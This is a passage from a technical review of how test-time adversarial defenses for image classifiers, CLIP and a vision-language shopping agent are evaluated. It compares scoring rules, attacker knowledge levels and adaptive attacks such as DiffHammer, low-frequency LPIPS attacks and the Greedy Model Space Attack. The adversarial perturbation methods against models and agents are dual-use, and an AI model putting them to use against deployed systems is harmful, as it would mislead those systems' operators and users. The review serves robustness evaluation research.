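| Evaluators | Defense and attack | Average of runs | Majority of ten | No failure in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | DiffPure, no attack | 90.98% | not reported | 76.56% |
| Wang and colleagues | DiffPure, PGD | 52.73% | not reported | 31.05% |
| Wang and colleagues | DiffPure, DiffHammer | 42.54% | not reported | 22.66% |
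| Kassis and colleagues | DiffPure, BPDA | not reported | 72.27% | 32.81% |
| Kassis and colleagues | DiffPure, exact gradients | not reported | 39.45% | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | GDMP, exact gradients | not reported | 16.80% | 7.03% |

(For comparison, Kassis and colleagues quote 36.91% for the earlier PGD attack on DiffPure and 31.05% for GDMP. Wang and colleagues' own table gives these two figures the other way round. The improvement on DiffPure is therefore about 14 points rather than 20.)

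The row without an attack gives the baseline for the resubmission score. Counting the worst of ten runs reduces accuracy on unaltered photographs from 90.98% to 76.56%, because the purifier sometimes spoils a photograph even without an attack. Comparing a worst-of-ten score under attack with ordinary clean accuracy attributes these errors to the attack too, so the clean score should use the same number of runs.

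The choice of score also affects how strong an attack looks. BPDA makes DiffPure fail at least once on about two thirds of the images, but DiffPure's accuracy by majority vote is still 72.27%, so the attack seems nearly harmless to a service that takes a vote.

Kassis and colleagues are right that one run is weak evidence of how the defense handles a particular image. But over a test set, one fresh run per image gives an unbiased estimate of single-run accuracy. With 256 images, the purifier's randomness contributes a standard error of at most about three percentage points. Readers would be wrong to take this estimate for the chance that the defense survives a persistent attacker.

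They also dismiss the average over runs because a few fragile images could dominate it. This objection is weak because every image has the same weight in the average. A better objection is that the average doesn't show whether a defense fails occasionally on most images or always on a few.

Wang and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimate of survival under M submissions requires at least M test runs. With fewer, the natural estimate tends to be too high. In the two-image example, an evaluator who runs each image once and treats the result as permanent would report 60% on average, although only 5.4% would survive ten submissions. For DiffPure, Wang and colleagues put the overestimate at 17.9 points. (The two figures behind it, 41.7% for one run and 59.6% for ten, make sense only as attack success rates, although the text presents them as robustness.)

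If the defense is right on k of K fresh runs, the unbiased estimate for N submissions is the share of all possible sets of N runs that contain no error:

$$\widehat{p^N} = \binom{k}{N} \Big/ \binom{K}{N}$$

With 40 correct runs out of 50, this gives 8.3% for ten submissions, while the cruder estimate, 0.8 to the tenth power, gives 10.7%. The 50 runs in MEFA's validation would therefore be enough to calculate all three scores if evaluators published how many runs were correct for each image.

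However, the published worst-of-ten figures come from a stricter test than surviving ten submissions. DiffHammer saves computation by using the same ten purifications to score the current image and to compute the next step, but it then returns the lowest score from any step. Kassis and colleagues likewise test ten purifications at every step, for up to 100 steps, and stop when the attack first succeeds. An image can therefore face up to 1,000 purifications before it counts as robust. A defense that is right on 99.9% of purifications at every step would survive all 1,000 only 37% of the time.

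Using new noise at each step does not solve this problem, because the evaluator still keeps the worst result for the defense. Saving one image at the end of the attack and then submitting it ten times would be better. Kassis and colleagues did something similar. Following a rule from Yiming Liu and colleagues, they tested the finished image 20 times and counted any failure as a success for the attacker. DiffPure kept 30.86% accuracy, compared with 48.05% in their single-run test. Part of that drop may come from the attack, which ran for 20 steps instead of ten.

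### The low-frequency attack and its different limit

The most extreme results in *DiffBreak* come from an attack with no ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limit. Kassis and colleagues reasoned that a purifier's noise easily drowns out changes that differ sharply from one pixel to the next, but that low-frequency changes, which neighbouring pixels share, survive better. They therefore adapted a method for removing watermarks from images.

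The attack adds a perturbation to the image, then passes the image through a chain of smoothing filters, each of which replaces a pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights are different for every pixel, unlike in an ordinary filter. The attacker adjusts the perturbation and all the weights together to make the classifier fail, and adds a penalty whenever the final image looks too different from the original.

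Kassis and colleagues use a measure called LPIPS to decide whether the two images are too different. It compares how a trained network's internal layers respond to each image, which matches human judgements of similarity better than comparing pixels does. They allow a distance of at most 0.05, a threshold they took from earlier work.

Under this attack, DiffPure kept 2.73% or 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10, depending on the classifier, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications. GDMP kept at most 0.39%. On ImageNet, neither defense exceeded 0.39% with any of the three classifiers.

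These figures are not directly comparable with the 39.45% for exact gradients, because the attacker is allowed different changes. An image within the LPIPS limit may differ from the original by far more than 8 steps in some pixel values. The results do show that a vote does not protect against every change that people would overlook.

These results are also weak evidence against purification specifically. Kassis and colleagues combined DiffPure with an adversarially trained classifier, and it kept only 0.78% accuracy under the same attack. They warn that other perceptual measures would need their own tested thresholds, since with a loose threshold, visibly altered images would count as successful attacks. A protocol could include an LPIPS limit, but those results would need a separate column, and static models would have to be tested in the same way.

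### How many runs the attacker averages

The number of runs an attacker averages under EoT is chosen separately from the number used for scoring. Papers often use the same letter or value for both, which makes them easy to confuse. If the attack averages too few runs, the measured robustness will be too high, no matter how carefully the evaluator scores the resulting images.

The noise in an averaged gradient shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. Wang and colleagues measured the effect on the score by varying the number of runs DiffHammer averaged, while always using ten runs for scoring. Averaging five runs instead of ten raised DiffPure's worst-of-ten score by 2.34 points, and averaging 20 lowered it by 1.77 points. For a third purifier, which changes the image to make it more likely under a diffusion model, averaging five runs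 raised the score by 4.89 points and averaging 20 lowered it by only 0.47 points.

Their results suggest that 10 to 20 runs are a reasonable start for these purifiers, but 20 may not always be enough. Croce and colleagues used 200 against ADP, and Kassis and colleagues used 128 for some CIFAR-10 tests. A fixed number would favour the noisiest defenses. A fairer rule would require the evaluator to keep doubling the number of runs until robust accuracy stops falling by more than a stated margin, and to report the result at each step.

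Wang and colleagues argue that averaging gradients over more runs won't help if different purifications of an image have different weaknesses, a problem they call the gradient dilemma. Suppose the defense fails on half of the possible noise draws when the attacker darkens a region, and on the other half when the attacker brightens it. The average gradient is then close to zero, though either change alone would make the defense fail in half of the runs. Wang and colleagues prove that ordinary EoT can do worse than an attack on only one group of draws if the best perturbations for the two groups are far enough apart.

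DiffHammer therefore estimates which purifications a single shared perturbation could defeat and gives their gradients more weight. To save time, it combines the gradients at the purified images and backpropagates the result through only one representative purification. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it usually came close to its best result within 10 to 30 steps.

The results from *DiffBreak* cast doubt on how common the dilemma is. With corrected gradients, GDMP's majority-vote accuracy was 25.39% under DiffHammer, almost nine points higher than under the ordinary attack. On DiffPure, the majority-vote results for the two attacks differed by only three images.

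But DiffHammer did better on DiffPure under the worst-of-ten score, lowering it to 10.16% compared with 17.19%. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to chance, but this one amounts to 18 of 256 images, somewhat more than chance would usually produce. A real advantage is also plausible, because an attacker who needs only one success can benefit from concentrating on some of the purifications. The advantage did not recur on GDMP, where the scores were 7.81% and 7.03%, so the evidence is mixed. Evaluators should at least choose the score before choosing the attack.

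### Fixed seeds and whether the attacker knows them

A defender can avoid the ambiguity by fixing the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random noise. The defense then gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image, and all three scores agree. The attacker gains nothing by resending an identical image, but a slightly different one might still get a different answer, so the defender would also need to limit the number of attempts.

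Lucas and colleagues tested whether randomness itself makes defenses robust by building fixed-seed versions of three defenses. An energy-based defense was almost equally robust with and without fresh noise, and so was randomised smoothing once each prediction used at least five noisy copies of the input. But DiffPure's accuracy under APGD was 67% with one seed, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% with fresh noise. Three seeds were enough to match the fresh-noise result.

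Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising, because the fixed-seed version keeps 67 of the 88 points. Later results weaken this conclusion. Stronger attacks put DiffPure's robustness at around 42%, so an attack that leaves it with 88% accuracy is far too weak to measure it. The 21-point drop could equally mean that fresh noise was protecting DiffPure from a poor attack. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also mentions the general concern that randomness may mask the gradients an evaluator relies on. Repeating the fixed-seed experiment with exact gradients would help settle the question.

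Fixed seeds also make a brute-force check possible. Lucas and colleagues pick between one and six directions around an image and test a grid of points along them, then run PGD in the same small space. On an undefended model, PGD with 20 restarts found every vulnerable image that any of their searches had found. On k-winners-take-all, the model whose misleading gradients had made AutoAttack less effective, it found 91%, compared with 95% for the grid and 63% for PGD with a single start. When an exhaustive search beats a gradient attack, the gradients are probably unreliable. The method covers only a tiny part of the space of possible perturbations, so it can expose a bad attack but can't show that a defense is safe.

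Whether the attacker may know the seed depends on how the defense uses it. Under Carlini and colleagues' rule, random numbers drawn at inference can stay secret, since nobody can know them in advance. A seed written into the code is closer to a parameter, and a white-box attacker should have it. The attacker can then look for a perturbation that defeats one pattern of noise, which is easier than defeating most patterns. For randomised smoothing with at least five copies, Lucas and colleagues found that this made almost no practical difference, although a fixed, known seed invalidates the method's mathematical guarantee. The DiffPure figures suggest that knowing the seed can matter more for other defenses.

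A defender could keep a fixed seed secret. Evaluators should then state that assumption and also report the result against an attacker who knows the seed, because a leaked seed is a more realistic danger than an attacker who predicts fresh noise.

Publishing the evaluator's own seeds lets others repeat the test exactly, but the scoring runs must use different noise from the attack. Otherwise the evaluator would test each image on the same random draws the attacker used to construct it, and a defense that draws fresh noise on each run would look weaker than it is.

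## How much the attacker is assumed to know about the defense

Researchers disagree about whether the attacker should know that a defense exists, and that assumption can affect the results more than the choice of attack. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested JPEG compression as a defense for an AI shopping agent. The agent's robust accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the compression and 8.3% when the attacker did.

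### Three levels of knowledge

A static-model attacker has access only to the classifier inside the defense. This attacker computes a perturbation on the undefended classifier and hopes that it survives whatever the operator does to the image, so every such attack is a transfer attack.

A design-aware attacker knows what kind of defense the operator uses but not its settings. Lin and colleagues give an example from a second task, answering questions about text in photographs. The defense compressed each photograph to JPEG quality 20, where lower numbers mean stronger compression. Perturbations built to survive qualities from 60 to 95 left the model with 70.6% accuracy. When the attacker, still without knowing the actual setting, added one built to survive qualities from 10 to 95, accuracy fell to 58.5%.

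A fully informed attacker knows everything about the defense except its random numbers. The attacker has the code, every threshold and the parameters of every network. Croce and colleagues gave their attackers this much knowledge in 2022, in line with Carlini and colleagues' rule.

The usual labels don't distinguish these levels reliably. In *ReACT-CLIP*, Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) describe a "white-box adversary" who has all of the classifier's weights but never sees the defense, while Lin and colleagues call an attacker with the same knowledge "grey-box". A reader therefore has to check which model appears in the attack formula.

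### Should a defense survive disclosure?

Security evaluators argue that a defense should work even if the attacker knows all about it. Cryptographers have long held ciphers to the same principle: a cipher should stay secure even when everything except the key is public. An operator can replace a leaked key in seconds but can't quickly replace a leaked defense. Secrecy is also hard to measure. Nobody can say how likely an attacker is to guess that a website compresses its images, so if a robustness figure depends on the attacker not guessing, nobody can say how long it will remain valid. Lin and colleagues therefore require that a purifier hold against attackers who know how it works.

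Researchers who propose plug-in defenses base their assumptions about the attacker on how people use these models. Anyone can download the weights of a popular model, but the code that an operator wraps around it runs on a private server. *Beyond False Stability* calls it realistic that attackers rely on the public model and are unaware of the defense. This assumption is especially plausible for images that an attacker posts online for many systems to read, because each system may have a different wrapper and one image can't be tailored to all of them. A wrapper that adds little computation and stops a large share of such images is useful even if a determined specialist could get past it.

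This argument works better for a private wrapper than for a published one. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025, *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*) and Malik and colleagues both released the code for their defenses. If operators adopt a published defense with its default settings, an attacker can download the same defense and practise on it. Assuming that attackers ignore a defense therefore becomes less realistic as the defense becomes more popular.

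### Test-time Counterattacks, step by step

The argument matters most for CLIP because so many recent defenses are built around it without retraining it. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another that does the same for text. To classify an image, it compares the image's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest. CLIP has almost no robustness of its own. When Xing and colleagues attacked it with ten steps of PGD and an ℓ∞ limit of only 1/255, its average accuracy over 16 datasets fell from 61.51% to 2.70%.

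Their defense, Test-time Counterattacks, uses only CLIP's image network f:

1. The defense adds random noise n of up to 4/255 to the incoming image x and measures how far the embedding moves:

$$\tau = \frac{\|f(x+n) - f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}$$

2. If τ is at least 0.2, the defense treats the image as clean, and CLIP classifies the noisy copy.
3. If τ is below 0.2, the defense treats the image as adversarial. Starting from the noise, it takes PGD steps that push the embedding as far as possible from f(x), while keeping the total change within 4/255. This needs no label. The defense takes two steps by default, and Xing and colleagues used five against attacks with a limit of 4/255.
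4. The defense averages the starting noise and the perturbations from all the steps, giving later ones exponentially more weight. With two steps, the last perturbation gets about 87% of the weight.
5. CLIP classifies the image with this averaged perturbation added.

The test in the second step relies on an effect that Xing and colleagues call false stability, in which weak noise moves the embeddings of adversarial images less than those of clean images. Xing and colleagues suggest that PGD follows the directions in which the network responds most strongly and stops where random noise has little effect, since such noise rarely points in those directions.

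With the defense, average robust accuracy rose from 2.70% to 39.17%, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than two points. Under the larger limit of 4/255, robust accuracy rose from 0.09% to 20.63%, but the extra steps reduced clean accuracy more, from 59.69% to 34.00% on ImageNet.

In all these tests, the attacker knew CLIP's weights and gradients but not the counterattack. A fully informed attacker could look for adversarial images whose τ is above 0.2, which would not trigger the counterattack. When Xing and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.05, so that few images triggered the counterattack, robust accuracy was only 4.56%, which suggests how far it could fall under such an attack. Adversarial images that pass the original threshold may be harder to find, but these tests can't measure how much harder because their attacks ignore the threshold.

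The paper's appendix describes a different adaptive attack, which runs PGD through a simplified counterattack with a single step of size η:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\; L\Big(f\big(x' + n + \eta\,\nabla_{n}\|f(x'+n)-f(x')\|\big),\, y\Big)$$

The attacker has to differentiate a gradient, as with GDMP. The formula leaves out the threshold. Xing and colleagues report no results for this attack, but they acknowledge that adaptive attacks can circumvent test-time defenses, citing the 2022 re-evaluation.

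They also added the counterattack to versions of CLIP that adversarial training had already made somewhat robust. Robust accuracy rose by 2.52 points on one version, 2.05 on another and 13.85 on a third, whose training had used no labels. The two small gains are about the size of those that better attacks removed in the 2022 study, even though the attacker here didn't know about the defense.

### Which model each paper attacked

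Two later defenses build on related observations. ReACT-CLIP, from Malik and colleagues, measures how much more an embedding moves under strong noise than under weak noise, and corrects the embedding more when the difference is larger. *Backdoor as Probe*, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), edits one layer of CLIP so that the typical effect of an attack produces a strong internal signal. If the signal exceeds a threshold, the defense repairs the image in three small steps before CLIP classifies it.

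The main results in these papers come from the following attacks:

| Paper | Model attacked | What the attacker doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | CLIP without the counterattack | The whole defense |
| *Beyond False Stability* | CLIP without any defense | The whole defense |
| Malik and colleagues | CLIP without any defense | The whole defense |
| Wang and colleagues, for earlier defenses | Not stated, probably CLIP without any defense | Probably the whole defense |
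| Wang and colleagues, for their own defense | Probably the edited CLIP | Probably the repair |

The last two rows are partly inferred. The paper's formula for the attack uses the original CLIP network, but its appendix describes further attacks on the edited one. Without the penalty for triggering the detector, the appendix's adaptive attack on the edited network leaves 39.6% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as in the main table. The main attack on the new defense was therefore probably this same attack. The earlier defenses don't edit CLIP, so the equivalent attack on them would use the original network.

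According to *Beyond False Stability*, two other recent defenses, AOM and R-TPT, were evaluated under the same protocol as Test-time Counterattacks. Papers in this line of work therefore adopt the static-model attacker from one another, which makes their results easier to compare but leaves the same gap in their evaluations. ATAC was tested against fully informed attackers, which shows that CLIP defenses can be evaluated that way.

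*Beyond False Stability* also justifies its choice on the grounds that it uses strong noise only to decide whether to switch on an existing defense, which then works on the original image. But a fully informed attacker could target that decision by looking for adversarial images that move little under strong noise.

ReACT-CLIP's results show how a defense can look better than it is when the attacker doesn't know about it. Its robust accuracy stays at about 60% as the limit on perturbation size rises from 1/255 to 16/255. Because a larger limit still allows every smaller perturbation, true robust accuracy cannot rise, and one would expect it to fall a long way. However, PGD run against CLIP without the defense tends to use the whole limit, and ReACT-CLIP corrects larger perturbations more strongly. An attacker who knew this could choose a perturbation that triggered a weaker correction than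 it needed.

Wang and colleagues went part of the way towards an informed attacker. Their adaptive attack raises the edited network's classification loss while holding the detector's signal p(x) down to its threshold t:

$$\max_{x'}\; L(x', y) - \beta\,\max\big(p(x') - t,\, 0\big)$$

With β at 0.1, robust accuracy on ImageNet fell from 39.6% to 27.2%. With β at 1 it was 34.7%, probably because the attacker gave up too much classification loss to avoid detection. The attack used only ten steps and ignored the repair, so a stronger attack could do better on images that trigger the detector. Counting an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under the attack at every value of β might also lower the 27.2%.

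### Hedge Defense and Anti-Adversaries on CLIP

Hedge Defense and Anti-Adversaries gave no clear gain over robust static models in the 2022 re-evaluation, yet they appear in both CLIP papers as working baselines. Xing and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used the same 16 datasets, and both ran ten steps of PGD at a limit of 1/255. For a limit of 4/255, Wang and colleagues give results for four groups of datasets under a version of APGD that aims at particular wrong labels. (They call this AutoAttack, but it is only one of AutoAttack's four attacks.) The last column shows the highest of the four results:

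| Defense | Xing and colleagues, 1/255 | Wang and colleagues, 1/255 | Xing and colleagues, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues, 4/255, best group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.70% | 1.0% | 0.09% | 0.0% |
| Hedge Defense | 13.81% | 11.0% | 1.19% | 0.1% |
| Anti-Adversaries | 12.01% | 34.4% | 0.53% | 2.7% |
| Test-time Counterattacks | 39.17% | 24.5% | 20.63% | 0.6% |

A gain from 1.0% to 34.4% does not necessarily contradict the 2022 results for Anti-Adversaries, because that evaluation used a static model that was already robust and an attacker who knew the whole defense. Here, the static model has almost no robustness and the attacker probably didn't know about the defense.

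The attacker's knowledge doesn't explain the whole difference, since perturbations transferred from the static model were enough to remove the gain from Anti-Adversaries in 2022. The static model also matters, because perturbations computed on ordinary CLIP are so easy to disrupt that even crude changes often restore the right label. In Wang and colleagues' test, a simple blur scored 34.5%, as much as Anti-Adversaries. *Beyond False Stability* added strong random noise to every image and raised average accuracy under attack from 0.01% to 60.5% on eight datasets with a larger version of CLIP. The gain from Anti-Adversaries is therefore poor evidence that its particular mechanism works.

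In its original form, that mechanism almost never changes a label. Xing and colleagues adapted it for CLIP by moving the image closer to the best-matching phrase, which can bring the image even closer to another phrase and change the label. This evidently happens fairly often, since clean accuracy also fell, from 61.51% to 57.35%.

The last column is more damaging to Test-time Counterattacks, whose robust accuracy was at most 0.6% in every group. If Wang and colleagues computed that attack on bare CLIP, a better attack by someone unaware of the defense was enough to defeat it; if they computed it through the defense, it was an adaptive attack by another team. They say they kept each defense's original settings but not whether that meant two or five counterattack steps, and two would put the defense at a disadvantage under this limit.

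### The same defenses against both kinds of attacker

Most of these comparisons vary other things along with the attacker's knowledge. Lin and colleagues instead ran both kinds of attack on the same defenses and images. Their agent, built on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, reads a web page with five products and chooses the one the user asked for. The attacker changes the photograph of one wrong product by up to 64/255, which is clearly visible, to make the agent choose that product.

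The unaware attacker prepared several perturbations on the agent without any defense, some of them built to survive ordinary web compression and resizing. The fully informed attacker started from one of these and ran 60 more steps through the defense, using BPDA for JPEG compression and EoT for the random defenses. The informed figures count the worst result on each page, including the unaware attacker's perturbation, and use fresh noise:

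| Defense | Attacker unaware | Attacker informed | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% | 60 |
| Added noise | 39.6% | 12.1% | 60 |
| Diffusion purifier with one fixed noise level | 85.0% | 50.8% | 60 |
| DC-4 | 87.5% | 57.5% | 60 |
| DC-4+ | 89.2% | 80.8% | 60 |
| SSNI | 45.0% | 30.0% | 20 |
| DiffCAP | 25.0% | 10.0% | 20 |

The last five are diffusion purifiers. DC-4 adds more noise where the model's attention is concentrated, and DC-4+ adds more noise than DC-4 to the rest of the image. SSNI and DiffCAP adjust the amount of noise for each image.

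DC-4 and DC-4+ had nearly the same results under the unaware attack. Under the informed attack they were 23 points apart, and their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Someone choosing between them by the unaware results alone would probably have taken DC-4, because it loses slightly less accuracy on clean pages.

The informed results are less reliable for the diffusion purifiers than for JPEG compression. The attacker averaged only two runs per step, far fewer than Kassis and colleagues found useful against such purifiers. More noise also makes gradients harder to estimate, so part of DC-4+'s advantage may come from a weaker attack. Lin and colleagues treat the informed results as upper bounds.

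JPEG compression is easier to attack because it is not random and BPDA works well against it. Lin and colleagues cite similar results from PRAC, an earlier attack on shopping agents. Compression at quality 75 reduced PRAC's success rate against Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%, and an attack optimized with the compression included raised it to 53.3%.

### Claims that each level of knowledge can support

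A defense that fails against a static-model attacker fails at every level of attacker knowledge, because a better-informed attacker can send the same images. Hedge Defense scores about 1% or less on CLIP at 4/255, so confirming that it fails there doesn't require an adaptive attack.

Success against a static-model attacker supports only the claim that the defense undoes perturbations a particular attack computed on a particular public model. That can be useful to an operator with a private wrapper, but it doesn't justify calling the defended system robust or ranking it above an adversarially trained model. Xing and colleagues report 39.17% for their counterattack defense, compared with 26.54% and 28.76% for two adversarially trained versions of CLIP. However, the attacker had full knowledge of those two models and didn't know about the counterattack.

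If a defense withstands a design-aware attacker, that supports the claim that keeping the settings secret is enough, but only for the range of settings the attacker tried. In the JPEG example, widening that range changed the result by 12 points.

A defense needs to be tested against a fully informed attacker before it can be called robust in general or compared with the static models on RobustBench. Even then, a weak attack can make the defense look more robust than it is, as happened with SODEF and SOAP.

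An operator can also compare results for the unaware and informed attackers to see how much a defense depends on secrecy. In Lin and colleagues' test, JPEG compression lost about 32 points of robust accuracy when the attacker knew about it, while DC-4+ lost about 8.

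## Defenses that learn from a batch or stream of inputs

Some test-time defenses update a classifier on the inputs it is about to label, so the label of one image can depend on other images that arrive with it or before it. Even an attacker who knows everything about such a defense may be unable to predict its output without knowing those other images. Evaluators therefore have to specify where the other images come from and who controls them.

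### Why a per-image score breaks down

The usual definition of robust accuracy assumes that the model's prediction for each image depends on that image alone. Batch normalisation, a type of layer in many image classifiers, can break this assumption. The layer subtracts an average from each internal value and divides the result by a measure of spread. A static model uses an average and spread saved from training, but an adaptive model may compute them from the current batch.

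Suppose one internal value is 4 for a photograph, and 2 and 3 for the other two images in its batch. The average is 3, so the photograph's value is above average and comes out positive. If a fourth image with a value of 11 joins the batch, the average rises to 5 and the photograph's value comes out negative, although nobody has altered the photograph.

If a defense learns from a batch or stream of inputs, its robust accuracy is defined only for a particular arrangement of images into batches. Evaluators also can't combine attack results image by image, because if one attack perturbs the whole batch and breaks image 1, and another does the same and breaks image 2, there may be no single batch in which both images fail. AutoAttack also drops the images it has already broken, so its later attacks run on different batches than its earlier ones.

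### Dent and the argument for moving last

Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, introduced Dent, short for "defensive entropy minimization". Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

Dent takes gradient steps that lower the entropy of its predictions on the incoming batch, which requires no labels. Lower entropy means a more confident prediction. An even split between two classes has an entropy of 0.69, while a split of 99% and 1% has an entropy of 0.06. Dent changes only the normalisation layers, mainly the scale and shift that each layer applies to its output, and resets them before the next batch.

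The basic version takes 30 steps and uses the same scale and shift for all 128 images in a batch. Dent+, a stronger version, takes six steps and gives each image its own scale and shift. It also rewards the model for spreading its predictions evenly over the classes, so the images in a batch still affect one another.

Wang and colleagues argue that the defender has an advantage because it moves last. Dent updates the model after each step of PGD, so the attacker always works with an outdated gradient, and it updates the model once more after receiving the final perturbation. In their tests with AutoAttack, Dent raised the robust accuracy of one adversarially trained network from 59.5% to 74.7%, and Dent+ raised it to 82.3%.

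A defense gains less from adapting after the attacker has acted if the attacker can predict the update. Wang and colleagues point out that Dent's update is deterministic given the input, the model and any earlier updates, and they cite this as evidence that Dent does not rely on random gradients. But determinism also lets an attacker who knows the whole batch run Dent privately and see its response before submitting anything.

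Wang and colleagues tried two attacks of their own that accounted for the updates. In one, they ran AutoAttack on a static network and gave the resulting images to Dent. Dent's robust accuracy was 50.0%, compared with 42.0% for the static network. This test probably had the same flaw as the transfer test for SODEF, since AutoAttack returns a clean image whenever it fails.

In the other, they placed one attacked image among 15 clean ones to weaken the update, and Dent still improved on the static network. They suggest that the network was already confident about the clean images, so the attacked one determined most of the update.

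### Runtime Masking and Cleansing

Wu, Yuan and Wu (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness via Runtime Masking and Cleansing*, proposed a defense, RMC, that adapts to one image at a time and carries the changes forward:

1. Before deployment, the defender attacks the training images and stores the results with their correct labels. For CIFAR-10, the store holds four attacked images for every original.
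2. When a new image arrives, RMC finds the 1,024 stored images whose internal features are most similar to it.
3. It trains the network on most of these neighbours, stops when the loss on the rest no longer falls, and labels the new image.
4. It trains on ordinary images to correct side effects, and keeps the resulting weights for the next input.

The store needs attacked images because training on ordinary neighbours can reinforce the network's mistake. If an attack makes the network classify a car as a truck, the closest ordinary images are trucks. Attacked images from many classes lie in the same region and are stored with their correct labels. Wu and colleagues argue that training on these images makes the network unlearn the patterns that attacks exploit.

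In their tests on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had 6.7% accuracy under PGD without RMC and 87.5% with it. However, the attacker computed the perturbations on the unadapted network, and the defender had filled the store using the same kind of attack.

Since RMC never resets, the label it predicts for the 500th image can depend on the previous 499. A test of RMC therefore has to specify the order of the images as well as which images to use.

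### The attacker's two-level problem

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021; presented at ICLR 2022) treats these defenses as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker receives a clean batch of images with their labels and perturbs each image within the allowed limit. The defender receives the perturbed images without labels and trains a model on them. A referee then measures the model's accuracy on those same perturbed images. The attacker knows the whole training procedure, but not the random numbers the defender will draw.

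The attacker has to choose images while anticipating the model that they will produce:

$$\max_{V' \in N(V)} L_a(F^*, V') \quad \text{subject to} \quad F^* \in \arg\min_F L_d(F, D, U')$$

N(V) is the set of allowed perturbed versions of the batch, and V′ is the version the attacker chooses, with its labels. L_a is the attacker's loss, L_d is the loss that the defender minimises in training, and D is the original training data. The problem has two levels because each candidate batch leads to its own trained model F*.

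Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021) stress in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, that the referee scores the model only on the batch it adapted to. A different test batch may therefore produce a different model with a different accuracy.

An attacker would ideally compute a gradient through the training. Checkpointing might make this practical for Dent's six steps. RMC is harder because a small change to the image can change which neighbours it selects. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by treating each trained model as fixed while they attack it.

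Their simplest method, the Fixed Point Attack, perturbs the batch to fool the current model, lets a copy of the defense train on the result, then attacks the new model and repeats. This process can cycle. Suppose perturbation A fools the original model, but training on A produces a model that resists A and not B, and training on B produces one that resists B and not A. The attack then alternates between A and B, and neither works once the defense has trained on it.

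### The Greedy Model Space Attack

Chen and colleagues' main attack keeps every model it has met and looks for a perturbation that works against all of them:

1. The attacker starts with the original model F⁽⁰⁾. For a defense with memory, such as RMC, this is the model left by the previous input.
2. In round i, the attacker runs PGD from the clean batch to raise a loss that combines all the models collected so far, F⁽⁰⁾ to F⁽ⁱ⁾.
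3. The attacker gives the perturbed batch to a private copy of the defense, which trains on it and produces F⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾.
4. The attacker adds this model to the collection and starts the next round.
5. After the last round, the attacker submits the batch that did most damage to the model trained on it.

The combined loss has two versions:

$$L_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{i+1}\sum_{j=0}^{i} L_a(F^{(j)}, V'), \qquad L_{\min} = \min_{0 \le j \le i} L_a(F^{(j)}, V')$$

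Suppose one perturbation gives losses of 9 and 1 on two models, while another gives 4 on both. The first has the higher average loss, 5 to 4, though it may hardly affect one of the models. Maximising the minimum loss selects the second instead, 4 to 1, because only the lowest loss counts. Chen and colleagues found the minimum version harder to optimise and gave it more PGD steps as the collection of models grew. They ran ten rounds against RMC and three against Dent+.

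The following results are for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. AutoAttack and PGD computed their perturbations on a static network, and Chen and colleagues then passed the images to the defense:

| Defense and base network | Static network under AutoAttack | AutoAttack | PGD | Fixed Point | Greedy, average | Greedy, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary training | 0.0% | 94.2% | 97.6% | 8.5% | 8.0% | 8.1% |
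| RMC, adversarial training | 44.3% | 77.9% | 71.7% | 40.8% | 42.5% | 39.6% |
| Dent+, network from Carmon and colleagues | 57.3% | 61.7% | 58.4% | 58.4% | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| Dent+, network from Hendrycks and colleagues | 51.8% | 58.4% | 54.2% | 54.4% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| Dent+, network from Ding and colleagues | 39.7% | 44.8% | 39.9% | 39.4% | 39.1% | 39.2% |

With the ordinary network, RMC labelled 97.6% of the PGD images correctly but only 93.1% of unaltered ones. The perturbation probably indicated the correct label, because the store held similar attacked images with their correct labels. This advantage disappeared once the attacker could practise on a copy of RMC. With the adversarially trained network, RMC ended up almost five points below the static model.

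The greedy attack did little better than the Fixed Point Attack against RMC, and the differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Most of the improvement over AutoAttack and PGD evidently came from simulating the defense at all. Collecting models mattered much more against DANN, a domain-adaptation method that Chen and colleagues tried as a defense. DANN trains a new network on the labelled training images and the unlabelled attacked ones. Its robust accuracy was 53.98% under the Fixed Point Attack and 5.53% under the average version of the greedy attack.

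Against Dent+, plain PGD on the static network was about as effective as any attack that simulated the updates. For each image, Chen and colleagues ran PGD 14 times and kept the perturbation that made the static network most confident in a wrong class. When Dent+ lowers the entropy of such a prediction, it reinforces the mistake, since a prediction of 99% "dog" leaves little uncertainty to remove. AutoAttack stops as soon as the label changes, so the network's predictions on its images may be uncertain enough for Dent+ to restore the right label.

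AutoAttack run directly on Dent+ with the Carmon network left 80.1% accuracy, but the same attack transferred from the static network left 61.7%. An attack with access to the defense should not do much worse than one without it. Wang and colleagues deny that Dent obfuscates gradients, but this gap suggests that its updates interfered with the attack.

Chen and colleagues tested Dent+ on seven networks. It gained between 0.9 and 2.4 points on six of them and lost 0.6 points on the other. Gains of this size disappeared under better attacks in the 2022 re-evaluation of nine defenses, so they are weak evidence that Dent+ helps.

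### When moving last does help

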